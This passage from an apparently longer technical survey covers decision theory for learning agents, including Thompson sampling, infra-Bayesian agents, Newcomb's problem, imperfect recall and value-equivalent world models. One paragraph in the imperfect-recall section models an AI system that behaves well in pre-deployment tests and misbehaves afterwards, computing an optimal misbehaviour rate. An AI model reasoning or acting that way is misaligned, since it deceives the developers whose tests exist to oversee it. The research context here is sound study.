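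An agent using *Thompson sampling* explores by drawing a world from its posterior, following an optimal policy for that world for a while, and then drawing again. In the repeated fork with p = 0.05, an agent that draws before every play goes Down 5% of the time, so it discovers the truth after 20 plays on average. A Bayes-optimal agent with ten plays would never try Down. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected shortfall of a Thompson-sampling agent tends to zero in every environment to which the prior gives positive weight, provided the agent follows each sampled policy for long enough to cover most of its discounted future.

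They also show, under the extra assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes, that its total loss compared with an agent that knew the world from the start grows more slowly than time. Suppose instead that going Down in world B meant earning nothing ever again. A Thompson-sampling agent in world B would still occasionally draw world A, so it would eventually go Down and lose 1 on every later play. A cautious prior would have prevented this. Extra exploration protects an agent from a prior that is too pessimistic, but it can do serious harm if the pessimism is justified.

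A different response is to look for a natural prior. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with short simulation programs more likely than long ones. Stable long-run frequencies in this process could have served as weights for the machines, but Müller found that none exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with few extra bits. The machine behind the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the standard one, so limiting the bits in that direction excludes very little. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

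Averaging over all the universal machines doesn't remove the choice either, because the resulting prior depends on how the machines are weighted. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies a predictor that has a prior over universal machines, each of which defines its own prior over sequences. Young proves that this gives exactly the same class of priors as individual machines do.

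For prediction, those weights matter less as data accumulates. Young shows that if the true source has a weight of 1/1000, the predictor's total excess error is less than about 10 bits, however large the dataset. An agent has no such guarantee about the actions it avoids. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, as Leike and Hutter point out, but it may never see the data that would show another policy is better.

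### Probabilities that do not add up to 1

Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Such a model is called a *semimeasure*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that the best policy can depend on how the missing probability is interpreted.

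In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half of the probability is lost before the reward arrives. The rewards at successive steps are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always taking the safe action has a value of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as the agent's death, after which it receives no reward. Always taking the risky action is then worth 2/3, so the safe policy is better. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. Any continuation is then possible, and they value a policy by the worst one. The only rewards in this world are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent should prefer it.

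A third option is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, which would make the risky policy worth 2.

| Meaning of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| None, after rescaling | 1 | 2 |

If the lowest possible reward were 0, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the first two interpretations would agree. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, so using the worst-case rule is a further choice.

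### Sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesian agents

This kind of ignorance can arise in ordinary gambles. Suppose one urn has equal numbers of red and black balls, and another has an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains that no single prior accounts for this preference, because symmetry between the colours gives red a probability of 50% in both urns. A *credal set* (a closed and convex set of probability distributions) can account for it. If the probability of red in the second urn may be anything from 30% to 70%, and a winning bet pays 100, then a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected value of 30, compared with 50 for the first urn.

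In the one-step fork, an agent that puts the probability of A between 0.4 and 0.7 would value Down at 0.8, the lowest expected value in that range, and go Up. A Bayesian agent that used the midpoint, 0.55, would value Down at 1.1 and choose it. Someone still has to specify the range, as with the prior.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* extends this rule to agents that learn. It is mainly meant for worlds that are too complicated to be among the agent's hypotheses. The guarantee for Thompson sampling doesn't cover such worlds, because it assumes that the true world has positive prior weight. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world without specifying the rest.

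In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working agent of this kind for simple problems in which the state never changes. Its belief is a set of elements, each consisting of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. A policy's value under an element is λ times the policy's expected return under μ, plus b. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across the elements is highest. It can also average hypotheses using ordinary prior weights, and keep the worst-case rule for questions on which it has no basis for a prior.

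After an observation, a Bayesian agent discards the possibilities that didn't occur. The infra-Bayesian agent instead adds their expected return to the offset b before it looks for the worst case again. It therefore still evaluates the worst case over the whole plan, which keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start.

Aryal and colleagues first checked that the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its set has a single element. They then gave it two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always picked the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm had paid more for a long time, because an adversary might be setting the chances. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme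 combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm, so the test shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, not that every reasonable prior fails.

The trap experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a −1000 reward. The infra-Bayesian agent uses the worst case for whether the world is risky and an ordinary prior for which arm is which. *Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knows which world it is in.

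| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected value. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior did almost as badly, with catastrophes in 64.5% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this without needing an accurate prior for risk, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent that had one. In safe worlds, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose the worse arm 99 times to avoid a trap that wasn't there. Worst-case planning seems worthwhile here only if the designer has good reason to distrust the prior and a catastrophe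 would be very harmful.

The experiments had few hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, and the designers made sure the true world was among the possibilities. The experiments also included Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's policy itself.

Learning the right set of probabilities from experience is harder than starting with it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an arm. For each arm, the true hypothesis allows a set of outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one from that set in every round. They measure regret against the best reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. By this standard, the agent that always picks the second of Aryal and colleagues' arms has no regret, even if the first arm would have given more reward.

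Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient learning algorithm for problems in which the rewards and the constraints on average outcomes are linear, and the possible arms and outcomes each form a ball. Ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the problem's size, its regret after T rounds is at most about √T, which is 1,000 after a million rounds. A simpler version, with regret of about T^(2/3), illustrates the method. The agent keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each arm, and plays the arm with the best worst case under that estimate. After playing the same arm for a block of rounds, it enlarges the estimate if the average outcome fell outside it. The agent never needs to learn about outcomes that the adversary could cause but doesn't. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

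## When the outcome depends on the policy itself

Even an agent that doesn't know the dynamics usually assumes that they respond only to its actions. The definition of an MDP includes this assumption, since the next state depends on the current state and the action, not on how likely the agent was to choose that action. The assumption fails when someone in the world knows the agent's policy and acts on that knowledge.

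Suppose a thief has studied the agent in the fork and robs either s1 or s2 before each episode. If the agent goes Up with probability p, the thief empties s1 with probability p and s2 with probability 1 − p. Up is then worth 0.9(1 − p) and Down is worth 0.9p, so the value of each action depends on the agent's policy. The policy earns 1.8p(1 − p), which is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice and reaches its maximum of 0.45 if the agent tosses a fair coin. This problem therefore has no deterministic optimal policy, although every finite discounted MDP has one.

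*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Newcomblike decision process* as an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards may also depend on the policy. Its practical example is a self-driving car. If the car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days that nobody else knows, caution will probably look worthwhile. But once other drivers learn that such cars never take risks, some will cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes part of the safety benefit.

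### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

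*Evidential decision theory* values an action by how likely each outcome is, given that the agent takes that action:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by what it causes. The agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so the probability q that it contains the million is the same for both choices. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is.

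The theories disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. With these prizes, evidential reasoning favours one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent a version with prizes of 10 and 1, where taking one box is the better policy above 55% accuracy and every policy ties at exactly 55%.

The case for taking one box is that about 99 in 100 people who do so leave with the million, compared with 1 in 100 of those who take both. An agent that knows this and wants money seems to have a strong reason to take one box. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) adopts this side's standard, that a decision rule should be judged by whether the agent ends up with the most utility.

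A defender of causal reasoning accepts the statistics but thinks they compare people whose opaque boxes had different contents. Whatever the opaque box held, people who took both boxes left with $1,000 more than people who took one ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000 if it held a million, and $1,000 against nothing if it was empty). A friend who could see inside would therefore advise taking both in either case. On this view, the predictor rewards a disposition to take one box, and by the time the agent chooses, it is too late to acquire that disposition. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, which Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

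Each theory also gives awkward advice in related cases. Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent should sign if it can do so before the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, the contract raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $690,000, but an evidential agent would expect $990,000 without a contract. An evidential agent would, however, refuse a free look inside the opaque box, because it knows it would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

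Evidential reasoning does worse when an action is a symptom of something bad. In another of their examples, a parasite makes people more likely to pet cats. Suppose half the population has it, and 80% of infected people pet a kitten when they meet one, compared with 20% of the others. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite costs 10. An agent that pets the kitten has an 80% chance of being infected, and one that doesn't has a 20% chance, so evidential reasoning values petting at 1 − 8 = −7 and not petting at −2. But petting doesn't cause the infection, so refusing gives up a pleasure without making the agent any less likely to be infected. An evidential agent could reply that it notices its fondness for the kitten before it acts, and that the act then adds no further evidence. That reply works only if the parasite acts through feelings the agent can notice.

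### Whether the two theories disagree about the world

Everitt and colleagues put both theories into one model. A hidden state s, such as the contents of the box, influences both the action a and the outcome e:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

An evidential agent values an action by weighting the hidden states by P(s | a), while a causal agent weights them by P(s). The two could therefore agree on every probability in the world model and still choose differently, which suggests that they disagree about how to use the model rather than what it contains.

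This disagreement isn't visible in an MDP, because an MDP contains only one probability of finding the million after taking one box. If we set that probability to 99%, taking one box is optimal under the Bellman equation, but if we use q for both actions, taking both boxes is optimal. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem can be an ordinary MDP when the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. So whoever specifies the dynamics in such a case also chooses a decision theory, perhaps without noticing.

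The causal theory also needs information that the probabilities of actions and outcomes don't contain. Everitt and colleagues show that one can remove the hidden state from any model and treat its effects as chance, without changing any probability the agent could observe. An evidential agent's choice stays the same, but a causal agent would now also take one box, because the model no longer includes anything settled before the choice. They consider it an open question how a modeller should decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. The best answer is probably that the two theories can share all their probabilities, but only the causal theory also needs a causal structure, and they differ on whether that structure should affect the choice.

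The reward can also introduce a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent whose reward is a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent's behaviour can then depend on two decision theories, the one the agent uses to maximise its score and the one the overseer uses to calculate that score.

### What a learner settles on

Most learning algorithms don't choose between these theories explicitly. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows the agent's probability p of taking only the opaque box. That box contains 10 with probability p, and the other box always contains 5. A policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the optimal policy is to always take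 only the opaque box, which earns 10.

Suppose a learner starts out taking one box 90% of the time. Taking one box then earns 9 on average and taking both earns 14, so the learner takes both more often. This lowers both averages, but the gap between them stays at 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

The optimal policy also violates the Bellman optimality equation here. It is worth 10, but under that policy, taking both boxes would be worth 15.

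A policy is *ratifiable* if, given that the agent has adopted it, no action is better than the ones the policy selects. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its value estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions it rates highest. Q-learning and other standard methods produce accurate estimates in the limit if the learner keeps exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and outcomes vary continuously with the policy.

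Ratifiable policies are not always optimal. The last row of this table describes a game that Bell and colleagues use, in which the agent plays against an opponent with the same policy. Each player earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise.

| Problem | Optimal policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with 10 and 5 | one box, worth 10 | both boxes, worth 5 |
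| The fork with a thief | Up half the time, worth 0.45 | the same |
| Matching an opponent with the same policy | always a, worth 2 | always a, worth 2; always b, worth 1; a one third of the time, worth 2/3 |

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the outcomes vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. Many learners almost always take their highest-rated action and explore at random the rest of the time. Such a learner can't settle on a fair coin toss, so in the fork with a thief its preferred action would keep switching. Learners that use a Boltzmann policy with a falling temperature can do better. In a lopsided version of the thief problem, where the only ratifiable policy takes one action two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that these learners converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough.

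Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose uniformly, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that such a learner almost surely never converges. Something similar seems to happen in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, when the reward is -10 for a loss and 1 for a win. In their experiments, learners with a fixed exploration rate kept switching their favourite action at longer and longer intervals, but there is no proof that they never settle.

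A learner that stops exploring can do better in Newcomb's problem. If it takes one box every time, it never finds out that taking both would yield more, so it may keep earning 10. A more dependable remedy might be to estimate the value of whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues mention this possibility but say its practicality remains to be seen.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent's policy can affect its prospects even if nobody predicts the policy, because the agent may have forgotten what it has already done. In a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, a driver is on a road with two exits that look the same. The driver gets a reward of 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both. At each exit, the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

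The driver can only choose one probability c of continuing and use it at both exits. The trip ends at the second exit with probability c(1 − c) and goes past both with probability c², so the plan is worth

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6c, which is zero at c = 2/3, where the plan is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The only two deterministic plans do worse, since always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1.

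A driver who could count exits would continue at the first and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4. If we include the driver's position in the state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with this optimal policy, but the forgetful driver can't follow it. If we instead treat "at an exit" as a single state, the driver can follow any policy for that state, but the dynamics depend on the policy, because the more likely the driver is to continue, the more likely any given exit is to be the second one. The specification therefore determines the best plan only if it includes what the agent can remember.

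### Judging the plan from the road

Suppose the driver planned to continue with probability 2/3 and has now reached an exit. Causal reasoning treats the choice as affecting this exit only and assumes that the driver will follow the plan at the other one. It needs a belief about which exit this is. The driver visits the first exit once per trip and the second 2/3 of a time on average, so 3/5 of all visits are to the first. Using these proportions as probabilities is called *generalized thirding*. The two choices are then worth:

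- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

They are equal, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

Evidential reasoning assumes that any new probability c will apply at both exits, since the driver will reason the same way each time. It is paired with a different belief rule, *generalized double halving*, which counts trips instead of visits. Every trip reaches an exit, so the driver learns nothing new about the trip by arriving at one. The value of a plan is again 4c − 3c², so c = 2/3 is still best.

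The belief rule has to match the decision theory. If the driver used the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 but assumed that a new c would apply at both exits, the quantity to maximise would be

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c),

which is highest at c = 1/3. The driver would abandon a plan worth 4/3 for one worth 1. This calculation counts long trips twice, once through the belief about the exit and again through the assumption that both choices change together.

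*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies the two matching pairs of rules in general. The best advance plan always passes both the evidential and the causal test. Any plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one, but a plan can pass the causal test and still be poor.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent faces the same choice up to three times without knowing which time it is. Continuing twice and then exiting gives a reward of 10, continuing three times gives 1, and exiting earlier gives nothing. If the agent continues with probability c each time, its expected reward is 10c² − 9c³, which reaches a maximum of about 1.83 at c = 20/27, or about 74%. Always exiting has an expected reward of 0, but it passes the causal test, because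 an agent that continued just once would still exit too early to get a reward. It fails the evidential test because raising c on all three occasions would increase the expected reward.

The same numbers could describe an AI system that must behave well in two simulated tests before its developers deploy it, and then gets 10 for misbehaving or 1 for behaving. If it could recognise deployment, it would pass the tests and then misbehave, but since it can't, its best plan is to behave about 74% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues include a family of such problems in their 2026 benchmark.

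The expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, and the 2023 paper proves that finding the plan that maximises it is NP-hard, even if the agent can't distinguish any of its decision points. For an agent that remembers everything, an algorithm can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Plans that pass the causal test are exactly those where no small change in the probabilities gives a first-order improvement, so gradient methods can search for them. Finding one can also be hard, but probably not NP-hard.

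The 2026 paper measured the practical difference on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished on 28% of them. On 72% of the problems, ordinary gradient ascent reached a plan that passes the causal test. A variant of *regret matching*, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better so far, did so on 90%. The regret-matching variant found the highest payoff of any method on 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient ascent.

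Among the problems reported in detail, Gurobi finished on the smaller ones, and the faster methods found an optimal plan there too. On one larger problem, Gurobi ran out of time with a plan worth 0.69, while the other methods stopped at plans worth between 0.55 and 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a case where the gradient and regret-matching methods all end up arbitrarily far below the best plan.

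### When two agents have to break the same tie

A forgetful agent resembles a team whose members can't talk to each other. In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues make this precise by treating each situation the agent can distinguish as a separate player, with all players sharing one payoff. The plans that pass the evidential test are exactly this game's *Nash equilibria*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The team may still be stuck at a poor equilibrium that it could improve on only if several players changed strategy together.

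Real teams have this problem even when everyone remembers everything. In the lever game, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues described in 2020, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, each receives its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they get nothing.

This problem would be easy for a single planner who controlled both players and could choose any of the nine tied solutions. In an MDP, any combination of tied best actions is optimal, but that doesn't hold for two players who choose separately. Each of the nine levers is part of an optimal joint policy, but if each player picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

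Training a pair of agents together hides the difficulty. The two learn from the same episodes, so once they happen to match on a lever, they can both learn to repeat it and earn the maximum of 1. But if players from different pairs are matched, and each pair was equally likely to have settled on any of the nine levers, their expected payoff is again 0.11, even though each player has learned an optimal policy for the partner it trained with.

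Strangers should choose the lever that pays 0.9. If they have no shared labels or history, nothing distinguishes the nine better levers, so a player can't single one out and expect the other to do the same. Suppose each player takes the odd lever with probability x and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. Their expected payoff is

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9,

which is highest at x = 1, where it is 0.9. The one lever that a well-coordinated pair would never use is the best choice for two strangers.

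Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players will reach *equilibrium selection*. In this game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the same lever, even the odd one, so the rules and payoffs don't determine which lever they will choose. A specification has to add a convention or a model of how the other player chooses. A single agent can safely break ties with a fixed order of actions, but here that works only if the other player uses the same order.

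### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent could also use its own reasoning as evidence about the other player. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on AIXI to develop a theory of such agents. Unlike AIXI, whose hypotheses cover only the environment outside the agent, an *embedded* agent considers hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it updates its beliefs when it acts. If the universe may contain agents similar to itself, its own choice is evidence about theirs.

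Such an agent still needs a rule for valuing actions. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and suits today's large prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. The rule requires the agent to give every action a nonzero probability, a requirement Everitt and colleagues also impose. An agent certain of taking both boxes couldn't calculate what would follow from taking one.

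The effect is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other copy does, so an agent that uses causal reasoning defects, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But if an agent that uses evidential reasoning believes the other copy will make the same choice with probability m, it expects 2m from cooperating and m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m from defecting, so cooperating is better if m is above 3/4.

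The framework therefore changes which joint policies count as stable. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. They prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if each agent's prior gives some weight to the universe it is actually in.

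That condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. If one agent adds another's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The other agent then has to add this new policy to its hypotheses, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem in theory with a class of universes rich enough to contain the agents that reason about it.

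The prior also determines how much the agent learns about other agents from its own choices. If the agent's policy and the rest of the universe are independent under the prior, an embedded agent that plans optimally behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one. A prior that favours short programs always links the two to some extent, because a universe with several similar agents takes less code to describe than one where every agent is different. But the link may not be strong enough to put m above 3/4.

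Similarity between the agents does not determine which of the nine levers to choose either. An agent certain that its partner would make the same choice would value each of the nine at 1, so they would still be tied. Two exact copies with the same inputs and a deterministic tie-breaking rule would choose the same lever, but two similar agents with different rules might not.

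## How much of the world model the policy depends on

An agent can be wrong about where its actions lead and still choose well. In the fork, Up always leads to s1 and Down always leads to s2. Suppose an agent instead believes that each action leads to either state with equal probability. Both states are worth 1 under optimal play, so the agent still calculates a Q* of 0.9 for each action in s0, and the same four policies are optimal in every state. Any other probabilities would give the same result, as long as both actions always lead to s1 or s2.

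### Models that agree on value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such models have in common. Take a set of policies and a set of functions that each assign a number v(s) to every state. For each policy and function, one can calculate the *Bellman update*

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′ and averaged over the actions the policy might take in s.

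Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions of the state if they give the same Bellman update for every pair of policy and function. If the reward is known, the models can differ in any way that leaves each function's average over next states unchanged under each policy.

The wrong model of the fork is value equivalent to the true one if V* is the only function in the set. They stop being equivalent if we add a function that is 1 in s1 and 0 in s2, because the update for Up is 0.9 in the true model and 0.45 in the wrong one. Each function that isn't a weighted sum of earlier ones adds an equation that the model must satisfy for every state and action. If there are as many such functions as states, and the policies together try every action, only the true model satisfies all the equations.

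Planning requires much less than this. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give every policy its correct value. The wrong model of the fork fails even this requirement. A policy that goes Up and would choose b in s2 is worth 0.9 in the real fork but 0.45 in the model. The model therefore correctly identifies the policies that are optimal in every state, but it is wrong about which policies are optimal from s0.

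Many other wrong models also give every policy its correct value. Suppose s1 has a red version and a blue version, every action in either version earns 1, and Up always leads to the red one. A model in which Up leads to the blue one still gives every policy its correct value. Grimm and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the world. It is enough for the model to match the values of all deterministic policies, but leaving out even one is risky, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

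*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang et al., 2023) sorts the features of a world by whether actions affect them and whether they affect the reward. A driver's actions affect the car's speed, which in turn affects the reward. The weather also affects the reward, but the driver can't control it. The driver can choose the music, but it doesn't affect the reward, and distant scenery is neither controllable nor relevant to the reward. The paper shows that the features that affect current or future reward are the smallest set sufficient for learning a policy, whether or not the agent can control them. An earlier method kept only the controllable ones, which would leave out the weather.

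Ignoring the rest helps when a model has limited capacity. The usual way to train a model is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can produce a model that isn't value equivalent even when the learner could have represented one that is. They also compared maximum likelihood with training for value equivalence on small tasks such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole. The latter generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was tightly limited.

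MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, is probably the best-known system of this kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that MuZero's model is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, but not the next state. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this training reduces an upper bound on the model's error in the values of policies.

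However, this kind of training can go wrong when the model is stochastic. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analyse a family of losses that includes MuZero's. In the simplest version, the learner samples a next state from the model and squares the difference between its value and the value of the state that actually followed. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.2, and otherwise to a state worth 0. If the model gives the first state a probability of q, the two samples differ with probability 0.2 + 0.6q, so the average loss is

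100 × (0.2 + 0.6q) = 20 + 60q.

The loss is lowest at q = 0, where the model gives the good state no probability. Training would therefore teach the model that the good state never follows, and an agent using it would prefer a state worth 1 for certain to a gamble worth 2 on average. This happens because the loss also penalises variance in the model's own predictions. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing several next states from the model and subtracting an estimate of that variance. A deterministic model doesn't have the problem, because it can learn to predict a single state whose value is the average, 2.

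### How much a model error can cost

A learned model is rarely exactly value equivalent to the world. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result with an early version in a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, limits the damage. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R and that, for each state and action, the model puts at most a share ε of the next-state probability in the wrong place. The value of any policy in the model then differs from its true value by at most

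D = γεR / (1 − γ)².

Every state's value is between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so a model that puts a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states changes the expected value of the next state by at most εR/(1 − γ). Discounting multiplies this bound by γ. The same error can recur at every later step, which multiplies the bound by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

As with errors in the reward, a policy that is optimal in the model loses at most 2D in the world.

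An error of 1% can bring the difference close to D. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step and has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently after each step. At γ = 0.9, the machine's value is 10 in a model that leaves out breakdowns. Its true value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.17. The difference is 0.83, and the lemma's bound is 0.9.

If the agent could instead choose a second machine that gives a reward of 0.95 per step and never breaks down, the 1% error would make the agent choose the wrong machine.

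| γ | First machine in the model | First machine in truth | Second machine | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 9.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 95 | 44.75 |

With the same model error, a more patient agent loses nearly half of the reward it could have earned. At γ = 0.99, D is 99 and no policy can have a value above 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

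An error in the model can also change the agent's choice without lowering its expected return. If the model wrongly gives Up in the fork a 0.1% chance of ending the episode at once, Up is worth 0.8991 in the model and the agent goes Down. It loses nothing because both actions are really worth 0.9.

The lemma treats all misplaced probability as equally harmful, although an optimal agent loses nothing by confusing s1 with s2. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a more specific measure, the largest difference between the predicted and true cost of any plan the planner considers. If no plan's predicted cost is off by more than e, the true cost of the chosen plan is at most 2e above that of the best plan considered.

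### Why better predictions may not give better plans

Average error on held-out data, the usual measure of a world model, can be misleading because some errors don't affect decisions and the planner may evaluate states that are rare in the data.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested the first possibility. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Six of the twelve state variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, matter for this task. The other six include a colour and the positions of moving distractors. The researchers added noise to one group or the other and gave every model the same planner. Two models whose total prediction errors differed by 1% succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes. The less successful one had most of its noise on the variables that matter.

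Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25. It was −0.84 when Wang and colleagues counted only errors in the relevant variables and weighted each by its effect on V*. They knew these weights because they had solved the task exactly, which isn't possible in most applications. Their attempt to estimate the weights from a learned model failed.

The relevant variables also depend on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe, and the ranking of the models reversed although their total errors were the same. A model that is value equivalent for one reward may therefore be useless for another.

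Results from larger models are less clear-cut. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) studied a model that learns from images and predicts its own compressed representation of the next image. They trained it for five more epochs on a task of pushing a block into position. The first epoch reduced the prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. The next four reduced the error by a further 11% but raised success by only 0.2 percentage points. Across the 15 checkpoints (five epochs in each of three training runs), the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

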